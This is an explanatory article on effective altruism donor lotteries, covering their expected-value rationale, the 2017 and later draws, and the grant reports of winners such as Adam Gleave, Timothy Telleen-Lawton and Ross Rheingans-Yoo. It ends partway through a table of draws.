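# Donor lotteries in effective altruism and their winners' grant reports

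## How a donor lottery works, and the first draws of 2017 and 2018

In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw picks one of them to direct the whole pot to charity. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution, so someone who put in a tenth of the money has a one-in-ten chance of deciding where all of it goes. Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, came up with the scheme, and he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, ran the first one in January 2017.

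The idea of a donor lottery comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them give away a tenth of their income, and they tend to treat choosing a charity as a research problem in which some answers are far better than others.

### Why a small donor might want to gamble

Researching charities takes as much work for a small donation as for a large one. In *Donor lotteries*, Shulman (2016) described a donor called Alice who has $1,000 to give. She could spend hundreds of hours researching charities, or hire someone to do it, but the research would cost more than the gift. A charity's staff also can't justify giving her much of their time. With $1,000, she can't found an organisation or create a new job. A large funder can invite proposals and pay for a whole project, while Alice can only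 add a little to something that already exists.

Shulman proposed letting Alice swap her $1,000 for a 1% chance of directing $100,000. She would have no decision to research unless she won, and with $100,000 to give, taking a week off work to think about it would start to look reasonable.

Shulman had made much the same argument almost three years earlier in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors* (2014), where the small donor goes to a casino or buys derivatives to get a small chance of a large sum. This works in theory, but some of the money is lost to the casino and to taxes. According to Shulman, a donor lottery's only advantage over gambling is that less of the money is lost.

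### When entering pays

Write *x* for a donor's budget and V(*x*) for the good that the donor can do with it. The lottery turns *x* into a 1/*n* chance of directing *nx*. The sum that the donor can expect to direct stays where it was:

(1/*n*) × *nx* = *x*

For Alice, 1% of $100,000 is $1,000. What can change is the good that the money does. If she gives directly, she does V(*x*). If she enters, she can expect (1/*n*) × V(*nx*). So entering pays when

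V(*nx*) > *n* × V(*x*)

In words, a donor with *n* times the money must be able to do more than *n* times the good. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The condition applies to a donor who cares only about the average result and doesn't mind that they will most likely direct no money.

It is easy to fail. A commenter asked Shulman whether he expected winners to do something more complex than hand the pot to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. Shulman replied that a donor who is confident that no amount of research would turn up anything better has constant returns, and shouldn't expect the lottery to do any extra good. (It might still save that donor some time.)

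The time saved is the easiest benefit to quantify. Suppose 100 people have $1,000 each and each spends five hours choosing a charity. Together they spend 500 hours allocating $100,000. If they pool the money and the winner spends 50 hours on the decision, the group uses a tenth of the time, yet the winner does ten times as much research as each person would have done alone. Each entrant has a 1% chance of winning, so the expected time per person before the draw is half an hour.

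Ben Hoffman, in *Claim explainer* (2016), included the quality of the decision in the calculation. His donor has $5,000, spends five hours on research and finds a charity that adds a healthy year to someone's life for every $250, so the gift buys 20 years. If that donor instead has a 10% chance of directing $50,000, and does the same five hours of research only after winning, the expected result is still 20 years, but the expected research time falls to half an hour. If the winner spends ten hours and finds a charity that is 10% better, the expected result rises to 22 years and the expected research time to one hour. In the notation above, V($5,000) is 20 and V($50,000) is 220, which is more than ten times as much. Hoffman also considered what he called the "lumpy" case, a new programme that can do nothing with half its starting budget. There the gain from scale doesn't depend on research,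 because the donor may know exactly what to fund but not have enough money.

In *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season*, Deere and Vollmer (2020) used as their main example a winner whose choice does twice as much good. They were then promoting the lottery for EA Funds, a set of pooled charitable funds with appointed managers. In a more careful footnote, they suggested that choosing a better charity within the same field might bring a 25% improvement, and that switching fields, say from health in rich countries to health in poor ones, might bring more than a tenfold improvement. All these figures are illustrations, not measurements. The argument also depends on the winner doing the work, and Deere and Vollmer told people not to enter unless they, or someone they trusted, would probably spend the extra time.

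### Why the other entrants' plans mostly don't matter

People often worry that a stranger with bad judgement will win their money in a donor lottery. Shulman replied with an example in which ten people put in $10,000 each. You have a nine in ten chance of your $10,000 going to a charity that someone else picked, and a one in ten chance of $90,000 of other people's money going to yours. Both amounts average $9,000, so they cancel out. Hoffman suggested that donors assume everyone else in the pool just wants a sports car, and enter only if they would still take the bet.

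There are exceptions. Shulman granted that the lottery could do damage if other entrants would fund something harmful and a bigger budget would make them more effective at it. A more ordinary problem is that some causes are small. A comment under the announcement of the second lottery gave the example of a cause whose supporters have $20,000 in total. If they all enter the same $100,000 lottery, there is an 80% chance that the cause gets nothing that year and a 20% chance that it gets $100,000, which may be more than it can use well. For those donors, V has diminishing returns, which counts against entering.

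The same bend limits how large a pot should be. Shulman advised small donors to aim for between $50,000 and $500,000, arguing that one giant pool would miss local opportunities and expose all the money to a single mishap. In a follow-up from the same giving season, *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016), he put the best scale anywhere from $100,000 to $100 million, which small donors would work towards through successive lotteries. A range that wide is closer to a hunch than an estimate. Still, both ranges include $100,000, the size he and Christiano picked for their trial.

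### The draw of January 2017

Christiano had a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder has already given the money away but may still recommend which charities receive it. Under the plan Shulman announced in December 2016, each $1,000 paid into that fund would buy 1% of the possible winning numbers. A winner would direct $99,000 of the $100,000 pot, and Christiano would send the other $1,000 to a charity of his choice as a fee for carrying the risk. He would also hold every number that nobody bought.

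None of this was legally binding. The company that administered the fund could have ignored Christiano's recommendation, and Christiano could have gone back on his word. The entrants relied on his reputation, and many of them knew him. Six of the 18 worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had grown out of it. One outsider commented on the post that he liked the idea but wouldn't contribute because he didn't know any of the people involved.

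By the deadline, the 18 entrants had put in $45,650, less than half of the planned pot. Christiano then cut the pot to that amount. His *Donor lottery details* (2017) lists all the entrants, from Hoffman with $100 to Timothy Telleen-Lawton with $5,050.

On the original terms, the entrants would have held 45.65% of the numbers. If one of them had won, Christiano's fund would have had to find another $53,350. If the draw had fallen on his own numbers, he would have gained control of the entrants' $45,650. On average he would have come out about $457 ahead, which is the 1% fee, but the two outcomes were nearly $100,000 apart. With the smaller pot, the entrants held every number, so he bore no risk and dropped the fee. Shulman gave another reason for the change, which was that a guaranteed winner meant they could learn from what the winner did. Anyone who preferred the larger scale could win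 first and then ask for a further bet to reach $100,000.

The draw itself went as follows.

1. Christiano took the whole numbers from 0 to 1,099,511,627,775, which are all the values that ten hexadecimal digits can express (hexadecimal is counting in base 16, with the letters A to F standing for 10 to 15). He divided them among the entrants in proportion to their money, at about 24 million numbers per dollar. Telleen-Lawton came first in the table, with everything from 0 to about 121.6 billion, or 11% of the range.
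2. He published the table and the terms, together with a hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Anyone who altered the terms afterwards would get a different hash.
3. At noon Pacific time on January 15, everyone looked at the public randomness beacon of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the beacon puts out 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each output carries a signature and the hash of the one before, so that even NIST can't quietly change an old value.
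4. The first ten digits were 0CF7565C0F, or 55,689,239,567 in ordinary notation. That is about 5% of the way along the range, well inside Telleen-Lawton's numbers.

The cut in the pot probably changed who won. On the original scale, Telleen-Lawton's $5,050 would have covered 5.05% of the range, and the number came up at 5.065%. With the entrants in the same order, Gregory Lewis, the next person in the table, would have won and had $99,000 to give away. The cut was not improper, since Christiano had emailed the new terms to everyone before the number existed and nobody had objected. But because such a change can alter the result, an organiser has to fix the terms in advance and be able to prove it.

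Telleen-Lawton, a former GiveWell employee, eventually split the money between a Czech effective altruism group and an epidemic-forecasting project. Christiano estimated that he spent three or four hours on the lottery. He also noted that the fund's $5,000 minimum contribution was a nuisance for small entrants. To get around it, an entrant gave to a charity Christiano already planned to support, and Christiano reduced his own gift by the same amount.

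### The Centre for Effective Altruism takes over

For the next round, Shulman and Christiano handed the running of the lottery to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement and then ran EA Funds. In *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*, Deere (2017) opened the lottery to anyone through a website that December. The pot went back to a fixed $100,000, with Christiano as the backstop, a funder who tops the pot up to its promised size and keeps control of the money if the draw falls on the part no entrant bought.

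Giving What We Can, which now runs the lotteries, gives a worked example on its *Donor Lottery* page. Alice enters a $100,000 lottery with $20,000, Bob with $10,000 and Carol with $30,000. Together they hold 60% of the numbers, and the backstop holds the other 40%. If one of the three wins, the backstop adds $40,000 and the winner directs the full $100,000. If the number drawn is one of the backstop's, none of them wins and the backstop controls their $60,000. The backstop's expected loss is 60% of $40,000 and its expected gain is 40% of $60,000. Both are $24,000, so the backstop breaks even on average, though it must be able to tolerate the variance.

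"No winner" therefore means that the backstop won. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019) records that this happened in the 2018–19 round, when a $100,000 lottery ended without a winner and an anonymous entrant won a separate $500,000 one. It happened again to a $100,000 lottery in January 2022. The entrants' money still stays in charity. Deere and Vollmer described losing entrants as in effect subsidising the guarantor, which makes the next lottery easier to run.

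Too many entries cause less trouble. If people put in $150,000, the organisers open a second block of $100,000, half of it covered by entrants and half by the backstop. One commenter asked why the Centre didn't let a single pot grow. Shulman answered that a surge of interest could then produce a pot too large to spend well, and that with a fixed size, entrants know their odds when they enter, whoever else joins. According to another comment under Deere's announcement, the burden of risk on the guarantor grows with the square of the stake, so it is about four times as heavy for a $200,000 pot as for a $100,000 one.

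The size of the pot therefore depends on who is willing to backstop it. Shulman backed the 2019–20 lotteries with discretionary funds he held at the Centre. Giving What We Can lists pots of $2 million in January 2022 and January 2023, then a single $100,000 pot in January 2024. The pot shrank because the earlier benefactor had stopped providing the backstop, according to an organiser's comment under *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*. The organiser kept the reasons private but said they had nothing to do with the lottery itself.

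In January 2019 a US government shutdown took the NIST beacon, the lottery's source of randomness, offline shortly before the draw. The Centre announced in *Announcing an updated drawing protocol for the EffectiveAltruism.org donor lotteries* (2019) that it would instead compute the winning numbers from the first large earthquakes after the deadline. Four days later an update to the notice reinstated the beacon for the draw, so the earthquakes were not used.

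### What a winner may fund, and whether they must explain it

The winner recommended grants, and the Centre made the final decision. Deere promised that the Centre would do its best to follow a recommendation, even one outside the usual effective altruist causes, unless it had a good reason not to. By 2020, winners could recommend nearly any registered charity. Other projects had to show a genuine public benefit and pass the Centre's checks, and organisations directly involved in politics were ineligible.

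In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that it was "likely to be somewhat averse to approving riskier grants", and offered winners in the US or the UK their own donor-advised fund for more flexibility. A year later Deere and Vollmer made the same offer but said they generally expected the providers of such funds to be *more* restrictive than the Centre. These restrictions matter because part of the hoped-for gain from a lottery is that the winner can back something a small donor couldn't. Entrants with an unusual project in mind therefore had good reason to ask about it before entering.

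The Centre encouraged winners to publish an explanation of their choices but didn't require it. Deere had first said that the Centre would strongly encourage a write-up, but he softened this after a commenter said that feeling accountable would make entering less attractive. Another commenter agreed that putting people off would be bad, but still wanted some minimal expectation that winners share their findings. Giving What We Can keeps the same policy, though it always makes the winner's grant recommendations public and will publish an explanation on behalf of a winner who wants to stay anonymous. The public record of winners' reasoning therefore depends on which winners chose to explain it. Adam Gleave, who won the $100,000 pot in the draw of January 31, 2018, wrote an explanation.

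## Adam Gleave's report on the 2017 lottery

Gleave was an early-career AI researcher when he won. His website lists a master's degree in computer science from Cambridge in 2016 and a PhD in AI from Berkeley in 2022, under Stuart Russell, a professor known for his work on AI safety. In 2018 he published a workshop paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's goals from its behavior.

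A public list of donations records that Gleave put $22,256 into a donor lottery. It was most likely this one, since nobody put more than $5,050 into the lottery of January 2017. If so, he had about a 22% chance of directing a pot four and a half times the size of his stake. A donor with $22,256 can already get a small charity's attention, so he probably had less to gain from the lottery than someone with $1,000.

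### What he wrote, and for whom

Telleen-Lawton, the first winner, had explained his choices in several paragraphs, according to a comment under Deere's announcement. Gleave took more than nine months and wrote a research report, *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018), on how he had reached his decision. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on November 12, 2018. He wrote mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he had picked still had large funding gaps, but he also expected the report to interest people considering a job at one of them.

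Publishing the research for other donors could make it worth more than the $100,000 it was used to allocate. Donors who never entered the lottery can use it too, and a charity that needs more than the winner can give may get the rest from readers.

This works only for readers who share enough of the winner's values. Someone who doesn't care about wild animals, for example, has no use for a recommendation of a group that studies them. Gleave therefore described his philosophical background and how he searched for candidates, to make the limits of his analysis clear. Gertler (2018) noted this in *EA Forum Prize* when the Centre for Effective Altruism gave the report an award.

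Gleave also published the measures by which he planned to judge his grants. Gertler thought this made the report more valuable because it set up a later post on the results. Choosing measures in advance is useful because a donor who waits for the results can nearly always find some measure on which a grant looks good, but it helps only if the donor later checks the grants against those measures. More than two years later, Nuño Sempere (2021), in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, tried to estimate what the grants had achieved. He relied on his own guesses about salaries and research output, and cited no follow-up from Gleave.

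### Where the $100,000 went

The money went to four organisations:

- the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group that studies several kinds of catastrophe, including those that AI might cause
- AI Impacts, which researches strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI
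- Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which studies the welfare of animals in nature.

ALLFED received most of the money. In *Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) progress* (2018), the charity announced that it had recently received $70,000 from "one of the EA Lotteries", and listed Gleave among the year's donors. The $70,000 must have come from Gleave's lottery, because Telleen-Lawton had sent the first pot elsewhere and the next draw after Gleave's didn't take place until 2019. The other three organisations therefore shared the remaining $30,000.

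So less than a third of the pot went to work on AI. AI Impacts was the only recipient devoted to the subject, and GCRI spent part of its time on it. ALLFED worked mainly on food, though its staff also co-wrote a paper on approaches to AI safety that won a prize in a competition run by the company GoodAI. It is a little surprising that Gleave, who would later make AI safety his career, gave ALLFED 70% of the money.

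The sizes of the organisations suggest one reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the largest charity working only on existential risk from AI, expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, so Gleave's entire pot would have funded it for about eight days. The same pot would have covered more than eight months at GCRI, which had a budget of around $140,000 in 2018, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 updates*. Gertler described Gleave as someone who "briefly had resources comparable to an entire organization", but this is true only of very small organisations.

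The split is also some evidence of where the gain from winning could have come from. ALLFED could have used the whole $100,000 many times over. A donor who cares only about the average result and still sends $30,000 elsewhere presumably expects diminishing returns within each charity, so that the next dollar does more good elsewhere. This is the opposite of Hoffman's lumpy case. If Gleave's stake was $22,256, he could have covered about three quarters of the total for the three smaller grants without winning, so for those grants the lottery's main contribution would have been a reason to do more research.

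### The case for ALLFED

ALLFED was concerned that a nuclear war or some other disaster could dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world. It argued that spending more on storing food or preventing war had reached diminishing returns. It wanted the world to prepare "alternate foods", which don't depend on sunlight and can be made from biomass or fossil fuels. One candidate, already used in fish farms, was protein from single-celled organisms that feed on natural gas. ALLFED had calculated that such foods could in principle feed everyone at least twice over. But the necessary preparation, including plans for converting factories quickly, was missing, and ALLFED appeared to be the only organisation working on it.

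The progress report estimated that saving a life in the present generation would cost between $0.20 and $400, after accounting for the chance that no disaster happens. It also argued that $100 million spent on alternate foods would probably do more for the far future per dollar than spending on AI safety. A famine caused by such a disaster might permanently end civilisation, make totalitarian rule more likely, or leave worse values in future AI systems.

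The person who made those estimates had given half their income to ALLFED for three years, which shows they believed the argument but doesn't make the numbers more reliable. Another regular donor later conceded that ALLFED's models had noticeable problems but still agreed with the general conclusions.

The charity's output was easier to check. In the 12 months before the report, journals accepted five of its papers. One argued that no country should have more than 100 nuclear weapons, because using a larger arsenal would cut harvests enough to cause unacceptable damage at home, even if no one retaliated. The staff also gave a dozen presentations, ran a planning exercise for a catastrophe, and hired their first full-time employee. Under "Mistakes", they listed a fundraiser who had left after a month, partly because mainstream funders were hard to interest in existential risk.

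ALLFED's papers and exercises can help feed people only if governments and companies act on them. A commenter on the progress report said their biggest question about ALLFED had always been how it would reach policymakers, and they were pleasantly surprised that it had presented at an event connected to DARPA, the US military's research agency. That is encouraging, though getting a government to adopt a national food plan would take much more than a presentation.

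ALLFED's price list for further donations gives an idea of what Gleave's $70,000 grant could buy, though it doesn't show how ALLFED spent the money. For $20,000, ALLFED offered to make videos showing households how to produce foods such as those made from wheat leaves. For $50,000, it would estimate how many fish the deep ocean could supply and what it would cost to convert ships to catch them. A chamber for growing plants in the conditions of a nuclear winter in the tropics, with supplies and an operator, would cost $100,000. Gleave's grant was therefore enough for the first two projects or most of the third. ALLFED's full plans for the next year came to $1.5 million.

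For 2019, ALLFED planned to study what would happen if a solar storm, a cyberattack or a high-altitude nuclear explosion cut off electricity over a wide area. Modern farming depends on industrial products such as fertiliser, so a long outage could also cause mass starvation. A separate grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for that study. The staff were also investigating whether a household could grow protein on natural gas and use the waste heat to warm the house.

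By then ALLFED had secured enough money to keep operating at its existing level through 2019. If that money included Gleave's $70,000 grant, the grant helped keep the charity going. Otherwise it helped the charity expand, and only the extra work can be credited to it. In 2021, Sempere thought ALLFED looked healthy as an organisation and believed that Gleave had raised its standing as well as its income.

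### The three smaller grants

In 2018 GCRI had about one and a half full-time-equivalent staff, published six research papers and led an effort to brief the US Congress on AI and national security. GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) describes the next year as one of growth, with a new programme to advise and work with people entering the field.

GCRI's larger size a year later is poor evidence of what Gleave's money did for it, because the institute also received $250,000 from another donor. Its executive director, Baum, announced the donation in *GCRI Receives $250,000 Donation For AI Research And Outreach*. It was more than eight times what Gleave had for all three of his smaller grants, and it covered research on governing AI as well as training and mentoring.

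AI Impacts already had a large funder, Open Philanthropy, which had first supported it in December 2016. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of $100,000 over two years. By 2023 it had made four more grants to AI Impacts, totaling about $1.38 million. The largest was $620,000 in general support, and another paid for a survey of experts on progress in AI.

Wild-Animal Suffering Research was in a similar position. It received $100,000 in EA Funds' *March 2018* (2018) round of animal welfare grants, eight months before Gleave published his report. The fund classed it among groups that other funders had neglected and that were typically too small for Open Philanthropy to fund.

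So two of the four recipients each got as much from a professional grantmaker in 2018 as Gleave had to give away in total. His grants to them may still have been good, since a charity can use more than $100,000. But he was adding money to work that others already funded, as small donors usually do.

Gleave's grant to ALLFED is the better example of what a larger pot made possible. *2018-19 donor lottery report, pt. 1*, by a later winner, cites the grant to show that someone giving $100,000 or more can make a real difference to a very young organisation. However, the Centre for Effective Altruism was already paying for some of ALLFED's research.

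### How readers received the report

The report came third in the Effective Altruism Forum's prize for November 2018, behind an account of a hiring round and a critical study of the climate charity Cool Earth. Gleave won $250 after a runoff broke a three-way tie for third place. The seven judges were the forum's four moderators and the three users with the most karma, the points readers award to posts. Gertler praised all three winners for organising their material clearly and not overstating the strength of their evidence.

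The prize is good evidence that Gleave explained himself well. The judges voted within about a month of the report's publication, before the grants could have achieved much, so the prize isn't evidence of whether he chose well. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran both the prize and the lottery, although it barred its own staff's posts from the competition and barred judges from voting for their own organisations.

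Gertler commented that he hoped future winners would write reports like this one, but another reader worried that it would set the wrong standard. Sempere later credited Gleave with making such reports "a thing" and speculatively estimated that the grants were worth between half and four times as much as a particularly valuable research paper.

Sempere found it hard to see how the report could have done harm. A reader replied that it easily could have, because some people may have given money to ALLFED, or gone to work there, on Gleave's recommendation when they would otherwise have done something better. ALLFED's more startling claims might also have put outsiders off research on catastrophes in general. The reader thought it unlikely that the report had done more harm than good, partly because they liked ALLFED and partly because Gleave had since become a professional grantmaker. The objection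 is still fair, and it applies to any influential recommendation. If Gleave was wrong about a charity, other people's money and effort were at stake as well as his $100,000.

### Gleave's later grantmaking

By March 2021 Gleave had joined the Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds that pays for work on existential risk, including AI safety. Sempere took this as a sign that Gleave may have been an especially good person to win the lottery. It might be, but Gleave was also finishing a doctorate in AI by then, which would have qualified him to judge many of the fund's applicants even without winning. The job also differed from his role as a lottery winner, since the fund has several appointed managers.

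Gleave later made grants as a regrantor on Manifund, a funding website. A regrantor gets a budget from a funder and decides alone how to spend it. A lottery winner is in a similar position, but is picked by chance rather than for their judgement. Gleave posted his reasons on Manifund for some very small grants, including one that covered a researcher's travel costs to help publicise a paper on AI safety. He thought the paper was good and the grant cheap. His main reservation was that such theoretical work might never make AI safer in practice. To decide the amount, he asked the researcher to estimate the costs and checked that the estimate was reasonable.

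Another grant helped an early-career researcher meet others in the field and get feedback on their work. Gleave wrote that an employer should usually pay for such things, but bureaucratic problems had prevented this. A large foundation might struggle to justify the paperwork for a grant like this, while someone who knows the field and can decide alone may need only a few messages to arrange it.

After his PhD, Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a research institute that works on making advanced AI safe, and became its chief executive. He is also on the boards of three other AI safety organisations: the Safe AI Forum, the London Initiative for Safe AI and METR, which evaluates AI models.

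## What other winners funded and published, 2017 to 2026

Timothy Telleen-Lawton won a year before Gleave but still had about half of his $45,650 left to give away when Gleave published his report in November 2018. He finished in 2020, and his *Donor Lottery Debrief* from that August reviews his two grants and his mistakes.

### A salary in Prague and a gamble on forecasting

In October 2017 Telleen-Lawton taught at two workshops near Prague for the Center for Applied Rationality, a US organisation that trains people in reasoning. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism handled nearly everything else, including the venue and food, for about 30 participants and ten staff at each workshop. He thought it did this very well, but its director, who had worked roughly full time for very little money, had just left for a paid job. In a comment on *Donor lottery details*, Telleen-Lawton wrote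 that he expected the group to achieve much less without a new director, and that about $20,000 would fund one for a year.

He eventually gave $25,000, the largest gift the association had ever received. This is close to Hoffman's lumpy case, because Telleen-Lawton's own $5,050 would have covered about three months of the post, and it is hard to hire anyone for so short a time.

He believes the association would otherwise have taken at least eight more months to hire its first employee. He thinks the time it gained made it easier to raise money elsewhere and helped it expand several projects, including a summer school on AI alignment. The eight-month figure came from his conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the association's leaders, who was in a good position to know but was also speaking about a grant to his own group.

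In late April 2020 a colleague told Telleen-Lawton about Epidemic Forecasting, a new project that combined epidemic models with forecasters' judgement to help governments and others respond to Covid-19. Telleen-Lawton thought the project would probably come to nothing, but that the possible benefits justified the gamble. It was deciding how many forecasters and software engineers it could afford, and institutional funders might have taken much longer to commit. He gave it the remaining $23,500 and added some of his own money. By August, Vox had cited its research and drug companies had shortlisted it to help design vaccine trials. That's a decent start for three months, though it doesn't show that the forecasts had improved anyone's decisions.

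### Three years to give away $46,000

Telleen-Lawton would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew if he had been giving $5,000, but with $46,000 he looked for projects that would do something different because of his money. Shulman had hoped for this kind of search, but it made the giving much slower. Telleen-Lawton was no longer satisfied with well-known charities that seemed to be getting enough money from Open Philanthropy and other institutions, and he took more than three years to find two alternatives. He considered putting the unspent half into the 2019 lottery.

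His two grants add up to $48,500, so the pot grew by a little under $3,000 while he held it. He estimated that an S&P 500 index fund would have earned at least $5,000 more, and called this his clearest mistake. His estimate assumes he would have sold in February 2020, just before the pandemic crash, as he did with most of his own savings; with worse timing, the missed gain would have been smaller.

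He thought his biggest mistake was probably that he hadn't advertised. Neither recipient knew he had money to give until he or a friend found them. The replies to his post suggest that he was right, since at least five other organisations used them to mention that they needed funding. (One commenter predicted that he would hear from 10 to 50 projects within two months, then forgot to check.)

Telleen-Lawton also believed that living in the San Francisco Bay Area had helped him hear about projects before larger funders did. A commenter in Sweden was sceptical, arguing that institutional funding already depends on contacts, and that projects far from the main hubs have the most trouble getting it. Both of Telleen-Lawton's grants went to projects outside the Bay Area, but he found them through people he knew.

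### Ross Rheingans-Yoo's $500,000

The anonymous winner of the $500,000 pot in January 2019 was Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader and independent economist living in Hong Kong. He gave up his anonymity in December 2020 to publish a two-part report, inspired by Gleave's. By then he had allocated $366,400:

- $120,000 to the European affiliate of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to farmed meat, and $45,000 to its Asia–Pacific affiliate
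- $100,000 to Fast Grants, which funded research on Covid-19
- $80,000 to COVID-END, a network of groups that summarise research for policymakers
- $15,000 to the Bottleneck Fund, which made small grants for water and sanitation during the pandemic
- $6,400 to Ian David Moss, a consultant, for research on further Covid-19 projects.

He had expected to support work on the far future or on building the effective altruism movement. But he explained in *2018-19 donor lottery report, pt. 1* that large donors already knew the far-future organisations better than he did, and that he expected people with new cryptocurrency fortunes to give more. This was two years before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. He found movement-building groups hard to judge from Hong Kong because the evidence was mostly personal impressions of their staff. He considered passing the money to the Long-Term Future Fund,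 but found its grants just as hard to assess.

Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, had already named the Good Food Institute a top charity five times in a row. Rheingans-Yoo justified funding it with an argument about what he called "relative opinions". Suppose ten features of an organisation each multiply its effectiveness. Other donors have studied five of them and guessed the rest, and they fund the organisation until its next project looks slightly worse than the alternatives. You have studied only one of the features they guessed, and it's better than they assumed. The next project is then worth more than they think, so you should fund it, even though you couldn't defend an estimate of the whole organisation. He thought this works only if donors who reason this way supply a small part of the money, perhaps 20%, because someone still has to do the full evaluation.

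In this case, he thought other donors overestimated how many people would give up meat for moral reasons. The institute wants alternatives to win on price and taste, which could work even if nobody's opinion of farming changes. The argument is clever but depends on knowing what the other donors believe. He gave little evidence of this beyond a general remark that people are bad at understanding those unlike themselves.

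The two grants were roughly 1% of the institute's projected fundraising for 2020. They were large for the European team, which had only two staff at the end of 2019. But Rheingans-Yoo expected the institute to move some of its other money elsewhere in response, and he didn't mind. To the extent that it did, he was making a general donation to the institute, which someone with $1,000 can also do.

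### Giving quickly in a pandemic

In March 2020, Rheingans-Yoo began looking for neglected responses to Covid-19. He expected most Western institutions to react too slowly, and effective altruist donors to hesitate because they were used to the kind of evidence GiveWell provides. Many of his leads came from a forum post by Moss and Catherine Olsson, who had both entered the first lottery in 2017.

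According to *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2*, he spent about an hour reviewing the projects that Fast Grants had funded and less than two hours looking up its scientific reviewers. He relied partly on his high opinion of Tyler Cowen, the economist who led it. Fast Grants answered applications within 48 hours, which he thought suited the emergency. In hindsight he wished he had given it everything he had left. That would have brought his total to $233,600, compared with the $20 million that Fast Grants distributed in its first month.

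His grant to the Bottleneck Fund made more difference to its recipient, raising the budget by about 60%. He read an interim report on how the fund spent the money, mainly on things like handwashing stations and soap, but did no follow-up research of his own. He also didn't try to find out what his grant had changed at COVID-END. Moss's extra research produced no recommendation that Rheingans-Yoo thought worth funding, though he still considered it a reasonable bet. His report explains well why he made the grants but gives little evidence of what they achieved.

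He concluded that he should have started sooner, acted faster once a grant looked good, and spent all the money by mid-2020. He also wished he had publicly asked for proposals as soon as he won, much as Telleen-Lawton wished he had advertised. He asked for them in December 2020, when he had $133,600 left, and expected to spend it within a year. He also planned another report and a review of the whole process, but the Effective Altruism Forum's index of lottery posts, which runs to February 2025, lists neither.

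### A winner who asked for advice

Patrick Brinich-Langlois won a $500,000 pot in January 2021. He confirmed this in July in *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?* (2021), where he asked the forum for help. He wanted to improve the long-term future but doubted that he could choose projects better than professional grantmakers without a lot of work.

Most of his options therefore left the choice of projects to someone else. He could give to the Long-Term Future Fund, or to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. He could also give to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for work that supports the movement. The median guess for that fund's funding gap was $500,000. Another option was the planned Patient Philanthropy Fund, which might invest donations for centuries before spending them. He also considered investing the pot for a few years or paying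 someone to research the decision.

A commenter asked why anyone who planned to give to a fund would bother with a lottery. Brinich-Langlois replied that he hadn't thought much about what he would do if he won, but that entering had seemed at least as good as giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, because a winner could still give the money to that fund. Another commenter thought choosing between funds was an excellent use of the lottery, since a winner has reason to read the funds' reports and compare them.

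Like Telleen-Lawton, Brinich-Langlois left money idle. About three months passed before the Centre for Effective Altruism invested his winnings, mostly because he procrastinated. He suggested that the organisers invest every pot by default. He expected this to add tens of thousands of dollars if the average winner took a year to decide.

It's unclear where his $500,000 went. He ended the post with a survey for readers, and the forum's index lists no later post from him.

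### The argument over publishing

In December 2018, soon after Gleave's report, forum users debated whether winners should write reports. The main argument in favour was that other donors could learn from the reports. Having to explain a grant might also make the winner think harder about it.

One critic admired the rigour of Gleave's report but didn't want such reports to become expected. Winners would then favour grants that are easy to defend in public over projects that are new, small or risky, or that they trust for reasons they can't easily share. Institutions already lean towards safe grants to established people. The critic guessed that winners could have two to ten times as much impact by funding what institutions wouldn't.

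Another user replied that pressure to publish would also prevent some grants that nobody could justify, even privately. Say that a publicly defensible grant does 1 unit of good, a grant with good private reasons does *b* units, and an unjustifiable grant does none. If winners don't have to publish, and a share *p* of their grants have good private reasons while the rest are unjustifiable, the average grant does *p* × *b* units. That beats the publicly defensible grant when

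*p* > 1/*b*

If *b* is 2, more than half of the grants must have good private reasons, but if it is 10, the critic's more optimistic figure, just over a tenth is enough. Secrecy could then be better even if nearly nine in ten grants were worthless. The user who made this argument doubted the figures, however, because most entrants don't have the contacts to hear about unusual projects. Some unjustifiable grants might also do harm, since a well-funded blunder can damage the movement's reputation. The critic answered that trust mattered, not secrets, because everyone knows some people whose work they have reason to trust and strangers don't. The critic claimed to know of about a dozen such opportunities.

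Telleen-Lawton's grants suggest that the conflict is smaller than the critic feared. He found both projects through people he knew and had no trouble explaining them. He published his reasons for the Czech grant before he sent the money. A winner can simply write that they trust the people involved, and the critic agreed that such a report would be fine.

Another worry was that readers would trust winners too much. People tend to take large donors seriously because they usually have experience, but a lottery winner may never have made a big grant. This argument persuaded the user who had started the discussion to edit the original post to say it was unclear whether reports were good or bad. But that user also expected readers to discount a winner's views somewhat, and saw value in hearing from someone whose mistakes differed from those of the major funders. Rheingans-Yoo stated how confident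 he was in many of his claims, which made this discounting easier.

### The pots, the winners and the missing reports

Most winners haven't published a report. After the first draw in this table, Giving What We Can lists 16 more between January 2018 and January 2025.

| Draw | Operator | Pot | Winner | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2017 | Christiano and Shulman | $45,650 | Timothy Telleen-Lawton | August 2020 |
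| Jan 2018 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $100,000 | Adam Gleave | November 2018 |
| Jan 2019 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $100,000 | Backstop | – |
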